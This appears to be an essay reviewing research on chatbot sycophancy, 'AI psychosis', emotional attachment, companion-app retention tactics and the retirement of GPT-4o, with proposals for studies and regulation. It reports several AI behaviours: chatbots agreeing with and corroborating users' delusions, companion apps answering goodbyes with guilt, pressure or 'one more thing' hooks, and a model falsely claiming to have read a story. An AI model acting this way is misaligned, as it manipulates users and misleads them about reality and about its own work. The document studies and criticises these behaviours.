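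*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate comes from automated analysis, so false alarms could inflate it, as they could inflate Anthropic's sycophancy rates. If the analysis wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 healthy users, those errors alone would produce a rate above 0.07%. The estimate also doesn't distinguish people whom a chatbot made ill from people who were already ill when they used one.

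Many chatbot users would develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect on their mental health. Psychotic disorders begin in very roughly 27 people per 100,000 each year, though the rate varies widely between countries. At that rate, 800 million users would have about 216,000 new cases a year. Some of those people would talk to a chatbot about their delusions, so even thousands of such conversations would not prove that chatbots had caused additional cases.

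Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, we might expect to see many more clinical cases. This counts against a large effect but not a modest one. A 10% rise would mean about 21,600 extra cases a year worldwide, which health services could easily miss if they did not ask patients about chatbots.

Health records do not yet show how common delusional cases are. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) describes a study that screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients and identified 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, mostly by worsening delusions. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher.

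In the reports to the Human Line Project that included a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, around or after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. This timing suggests a possible link, but only 86 reports included a date, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and chatbot use was growing anyway.

### Objections to the term "AI psychosis"

Nielsen and Osler think the term "AI psychosis" covers too much. Some researchers define it so broadly that worse anxiety after heavy chatbot use would count, although an anxious person usually knows that the worry is excessive. The term also groups delusions by subject. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatments, and the same may be true of a belief that a chatbot is conscious.

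Delusions about technology predate chatbots. In 1810, a doctor published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler suspect that chatbots have mostly given old kinds of delusion a new subject. They also object to the comparison with *folie à deux*, in which one person with psychosis passes a delusion to another, because a chatbot cannot have psychosis. Their criticism of the name is fair, but the feedback loop does not require the chatbot to believe anything.

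They do think chatbots may cause something new called existential drift, a gradual change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary. That sense normally stays stable partly because other people see the same events from their own point of view and sometimes object. A chatbot has no independent view of the world, but it can seem like someone who does. A user may therefore feel that they share a view of reality with someone while moving away from the one they share with other people.

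Existential drift falls between the two positions. Nielsen and Osler compare it to what happens in cults and conspiracy groups, except that the user has no real community. They do not consider it an illness in itself, but they think it could contribute, probably only alongside other causes, to psychosis, in which a person can no longer step back from their own perspective. For most users, the chatbot is one influence among many and the effect may be slight. The idea is speculative, and testing it would require a measure that distinguishes drift from an ordinary change of opinion.

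### Signs of a continuum in young adults

In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 who were not selected for having experienced harm. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored high on a screening questionnaire for early psychotic symptoms. A high score is not a diagnosis, but it is a reason for a proper assessment.

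| Habit or statement | Low risk | Elevated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| "AI communicates things to me that only I can understand" | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| "I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI" | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| "AI systems use data from their users to influence world events" | 10.6% | 27.0% |

People at low risk also had these experiences. They made up 46 of the 107 people who thought that AI told them things only they could understand. Across the whole sample, people with more psychotic symptoms tended to report more delusion-like experiences with AI (a correlation of 0.40). This correlation was much weaker within the low-risk group (0.11).

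That is some evidence of a continuum, but it concerns people's symptoms rather than their exposure to chatbots. Like other one-off surveys, it also cannot show whether AI use increased the symptoms. Agreeing with some of the survey's statements is a poor sign of delusion, since a person could come to suspect that companies use data to influence world events just by reading the news.

### Why ordinary use needs its own research

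Even if delusional cases turn out to be separate from ordinary use, the milder effects could matter because so many people use chatbots. To take invented rates, if chatbots caused delusions in one in 100,000 of 800 million users each year, 8,000 people would be affected. If they also led one in 200 users to leave a quarrel unresolved that they would otherwise have made up, there would be 4 million unresolved quarrels. The total harm from each would be equal if a case of delusion were 500 times as bad as an unresolved quarrel. This example shows why an estimate of one kind of harm cannot replace an estimate of the other.

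Severe harm and small shifts in judgement also have to be studied in different samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one person in 100,000, researchers would have to follow about 300,000 people. A trial the size of Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study would have about a 1.4% chance. Researchers therefore need clinical records and large reporting systems to study severe harm, and randomised trials with ordinary users to study small shifts, such as becoming slightly too sure about a quarrel. Case reports would never reveal those shifts because people don't seek treatment for them.

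In another paper, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that lonely people deliberately seek emotional support from companion apps. That view also fits poorly with the British survey described at the start, in which general-purpose assistants accounted for most social and emotional use. Research limited to companion apps or psychiatric patients would miss most of the people concerned.

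In *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed posts and comments that 54,014 Reddit users wrote in the second half of 2025. They identified five user concerns: delusions, distorted accounts of events, blaming users for the chatbot's mistakes, addiction, and psychological support without professional supervision. One user asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it confirmed every suspicion. The user later realised that they had read too much into things and that following its advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute.

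Noshin and Sultana put this complaint under "inducing delusion", along with a report of someone who became psychotic and declared a friend a prophet. This grouping treats the two cases as continuous, which researchers still need to test. Noshin and Sultana estimated that about 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions, but they based this on keywords and had searched for posts related to sycophancy, so the figure does not show how many users are affected.

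The remedies users suggested suit the milder problem better. They told the chatbot to challenge them, started a new chat without stored memories, or compared answers from several models. Someone who doubts their own account of a quarrel might well do this, but a person with a fixed delusion is unlikely to ask to be contradicted and may need help from family or a doctor.

### Whether it would help to treat chatbots as tools

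Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that people should treat chatbots primarily as tools that support human relationships, not as substitutes for them. They also argue that the developer adjusts the model to what users like while users come to favour what the model reinforces, and that this loop may amplify harmful beliefs even in people who use chatbots mainly for practical purposes.

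If so, treating chatbots as tools might reduce attachment but leave users just as willing to accept a bad answer. A person can consult a chatbot as they would a reference book and still believe a one-sided answer. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. They suggest that as chatbots become more common, their apparent impartiality may influence the public more than companionship does.

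### Findings that would support continuity

The most direct evidence that delusional cases are continuous with ordinary use would be that beliefs change more as chatbots agree more often. Researchers could have people discuss a harmless false belief, such as a supposed pattern in lottery numbers, with chatbots randomly assigned to agree in none, a quarter, half or three-quarters of their replies. If the cases are continuous, confidence in the belief should rise with each step even among people at low risk of psychosis, and probably faster among those at higher risk. If only the high-risk group changed, a separate explanation for delusional cases would be more plausible.

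The researchers should also show participants clear evidence against the belief and record who gives it up. Earlier experiments have shown that agreement can make ordinary people more certain, but a delusion also resists correction. If participants grew steadily more confident and then readily changed their minds, the experiment would support a continuum between ordinary use and delusional cases in confidence, but not in resistance to correction.

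Researchers could not ethically try to cause delusions, so they would have to study severe cases through existing records. They could compare affected users with people of similar age, health and chatbot use who stayed well, using only messages from before the first symptoms. If the affected users' early conversations contained more of the one-sided agreement that distorts judgement in ordinary use, that would support the view that delusional cases are an extreme of ordinary use.

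The staggered release suggested earlier could also help, if a company used it to introduce a less agreeable chatbot and tracked users' health with their consent. If everyday overconfidence and new delusions both became less common, that would be strong evidence of a shared cause. If only overconfidence fell, and the study was large enough to detect a change in something as rare as delusions, the delusions would probably need another explanation.

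## Should chatbots be as agreeable and warm as users want?

Given a choice of chatbots, the user in the quarrel would probably pick the one that took their side. A company might see no reason to interfere, since its customers are mostly adults who know what they like. But people who enjoy a chatbot's agreement may not realise how freely it agrees, and the company has a financial interest in keeping them coming back.

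### What people choose when they can compare

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 US adults to discuss a personal situation with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Participants had three rounds of conversation with each chatbot and knew them only as Models A, B and C. They then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to.

The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the votes, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The published statistics imply that the other two received about 25% and 20%. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations made a significant difference. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best. Compared with people who chose the challenging chatbot, they found their choice easier to talk to but were no more likely to say that it gave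 the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

Most of those who picked the sycophantic chatbot therefore seem to have wanted a pleasant conversation rather than the best answer. That is reasonable, but the study shows only what people preferred after a few minutes. Nobody told them that one of the models had instructions to support whatever they said. If the researchers had told half the participants, they could have checked whether that half was less likely to pick it.

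### The case for respecting the choice

Some people argue that adults should be as free to choose a warm or flattering chatbot as they are to choose flattering friends, sentimental films and horoscopes. They can add that comfort is valuable in itself, especially to people who get little of it elsewhere. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* reports that when OpenAI made ChatGPT less warm in August 2025, some users found the new model condescending and resented losing the choice of model. It also criticises OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for treating people's feelings as a problem for the company to correct.

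Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial gives this side some support. Despite the small drop in social satisfaction, people's emotional wellbeing was no worse with the sycophantic chatbot than with the others. A company therefore could not cite a loss of wellbeing in this trial as a reason to take the agreeable version away for users' own good.

Experts disagree too. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 workshop at which 13 researchers sorted the features that make chatbots emotionally powerful. They flagged only a few as clear risks, notably sycophancy and humanlike traits. Even for these features, some wanted developers to curb them, while others thought users should be free to choose them.

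### The case against

What people like at first can be a poor guide to what they will like later. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm models lost most of their extra appeal within a month. People can also keep up a habit that does them no good. When Zhao and colleagues asked regular ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks, the users became slightly less lonely, although they had been free to stop at any time.

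A more serious objection is that users who mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an objective one do not know what they are choosing. Respect for their autonomy is a reason to correct that mistake before treating their choice as final.

A user's choice of chatbot also affects other people. John Stuart Mill thought that society could restrain adults to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. The friend who cancelled the weekend did not choose the chatbot, but may miss out on an apology because of it. This is not enough to justify a ban, since a sister's bad advice can have the same effect, but it does mean that the effect on others matters as well as the user's taste.

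These objections apply more to agreement than to warmth. Users can tell when a chatbot is warm, but they may not know that the verdict they like is one it gives nearly everyone. It therefore makes sense to give users more say over a chatbot's tone than over how readily it takes their side, if developers can adjust the two separately.

### Chatbots that delay goodbyes

Some companion apps make it harder to leave a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested six apps by ending 200 short conversations on each with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The share of replies that used guilt, pressure or a hint of something still to come was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The paper's average of 37% leaves out the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness and had no such replies. A GPT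 model wrote the users' side of the conversations, although the abstract describes the goodbyes as "real farewells".

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further time |
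|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Says that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

The paper's headline increase of "up to 14x" refers to the number of messages after the chatbot hinted at one more thing. The time people stayed rose only about sixfold. Statistically, curiosity and anger explained some of the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to one of the five manipulative messages. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, as they might with a person reluctant to hang up.

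These results are the clearest evidence that more use need not mean more satisfaction. However, the effect was small in absolute terms, at less than a minute and a half. Participants had also only just started using the chatbot. People who have used a companion for months might feel guiltier about leaving, or might have learned to ignore the guilt.

The market may correct some of this. In a final experiment, chatbots that responded manipulatively when users said goodbye made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot was coercive or needy. But if users punish only crude tactics, companies will have a reason to switch to subtler ones, such as hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to share, which kept people in the conversation longest.

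### When a company changes a chatbot people love

Some users suffer when a company makes a chatbot less intimate or warm. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and colleagues studied 54,861 Reddit posts written in the 30 days before and after two such changes. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model.

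According to Boles, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Expressions of sadness and anger about a loss also increased on both. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing such a loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

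The researchers measured people's language, not their health, and Reddit users are not typical of the public. Many posts were about ordinary faults. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), another study of Reddit, paraphrases a user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) reports that at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 showed emotional involvement. If that figure is roughly right, most complaints may have had little to do with attachment, and the rise from 20% to 33% should not be read as a rise in grief.

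The evidence of real loss is stronger for Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey in which Replika users imagined losing various things they were fond of. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app or car, but to mourn it more than any other technology. They expected to mourn only a pet more.

Grief shows that people valued what they lost, but not that it was good for them, since people also grieve for relationships that made them miserable. Still, users' grief is a reason for companies to make changes carefully, even changes that will benefit users in the long run.

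### What happened to GPT-4o

The protest over GPT-4o began within hours. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the #Keep4o campaign. The Decoder reports that Lai analysed 1,482 posts and found users grieving as they might for a dead friend. Others had built their work around the model.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. In October 2025, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT should act like a friend "only if you want".

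On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users' feedback had shaped the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that people could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that would be about 800,000 people. Campaigners disputed the 0.1% figure because free users could not select the model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March as the removal date for GPT-5.1.

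量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the campaign to save GPT-4o has continued. Just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, and 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model by 11 October. Some supporters now ask only that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

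Software developers could still use GPT-4o after February, but on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining versions on 14 January 2027. That gives developers three months' notice, compared with the 15 days given to people who talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### Personality settings and reminders

OpenAI's warmth controls let people choose a tone without imposing it on everyone. But they are unlikely to protect users from sycophancy, because most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the others. The researchers conclude that such options probably won't be enough and that developers need to change the models. Anthropic's work on relationship advice shows that training can reduce sycophancy. A warmth setting may even make matters worse, since models trained to be warmer have tended to become less accurate and more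 agreeable.

Lawmakers have often preferred to require reminders that users are talking to a chatbot. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's Senate Bill 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires a notice if a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break.

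There is little reason to expect such reminders to do much in ordinary use. Labelling advice as AI-written did not stop it from swaying people's judgement, and people can become attached to a chatbot without being fooled. Scientific American describes users of the companion app Soulmate who knew their companion was not a person but still grieved when the app closed. A three-hour reminder would also hardly ever have appeared in Fang and colleagues' trial, where nobody averaged even half an hour a day.

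A notice about how often the chatbot agrees, which Chandra and colleagues simulated, might help more. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether telling people about a chatbot's style, or warning them about its effects, would change what they choose.

### Rules against manipulative design

The case for regulation is stronger for tactics that chatbots use to keep people talking after they say goodbye. Users would lose little from a rule against these tactics, because enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and companion apps can work without them, as Flourish does. Inspectors could also check compliance by saying goodbye to a chatbot a few hundred times, which is much easier than deciding whether it was right to take someone's side in a quarrel.

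Existing laws address only part of the problem. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, but only if those techniques cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A trick that wastes 80 seconds of someone's time would probably not qualify, though months of such tricks might. An early version of California's bill would have required operators to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use through unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

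China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing humanlike chatbots to replace social contact or foster addiction, and from obstructing users who wanted to leave. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The rule about leaving has direct experimental support. Providers would find it much harder to detect dependence, which the draft also expected of them, because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure it.

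### Tests before release

Early users liked the update that OpenAI had to withdraw in April 2025, just as most participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic chatbot. A company that relies on first impressions will therefore tend to approve the wrong model. Month-long trials would be slower, but they could show whether users still liked the chatbot and how those users were getting on with other people.

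Monitoring after release could catch what those tests miss. The study behind *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* covered 137,154 posts from a ChatGPT forum and found that emotional dependence began to rise almost as soon as GPT-4o appeared. Its researchers say their system could have detected the trend months before it became a public issue, though warnings are easier to spot in hindsight. OpenAI had also already listed emotional dependence as a risk in its 2024 safety report on GPT-4o. Tests and monitoring help only if the company decides beforehand what result would make it delay or change a model.

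### Notice before a model disappears

Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, compare the loss of a supportive chatbot with the end of therapy. A therapist and client normally plan the ending together, and clients who agree to it feel better prepared than those whose therapist imposes it. A company, however, can close or alter a chatbot without asking its users. Kelly and colleagues point out that an update that changes a chatbot's personality may feel like an ending even though the service still runs.

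*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) recommends warning users before a chatbot closes and reducing the service gradually where possible. If a chatbot has to close suddenly, it should explain why, acknowledge that distress is normal and help the user plan other sources of support. People at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, may need a longer transition and contact with a human service. The paper finds that no platform has yet designed an ending of this kind. According to the forum summary *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, the paper also suggests letting users export their conversations in readable form and reviewing the psychological effects of major updates before releasing them.

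Nobody has shown that these measures reduce distress. The reaction to GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance, was milder than the reaction to Replika's sudden change. But Replika's users had often chosen it for intimacy and lost an intimate feature, so the difference may have nothing to do with notice. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to get two weeks' or three months' warning before it retires a model, then asking both groups how they feel a month after losing it. In the meantime, longer notice costs companies little, and they can give it without deciding whether users were right to become attached.
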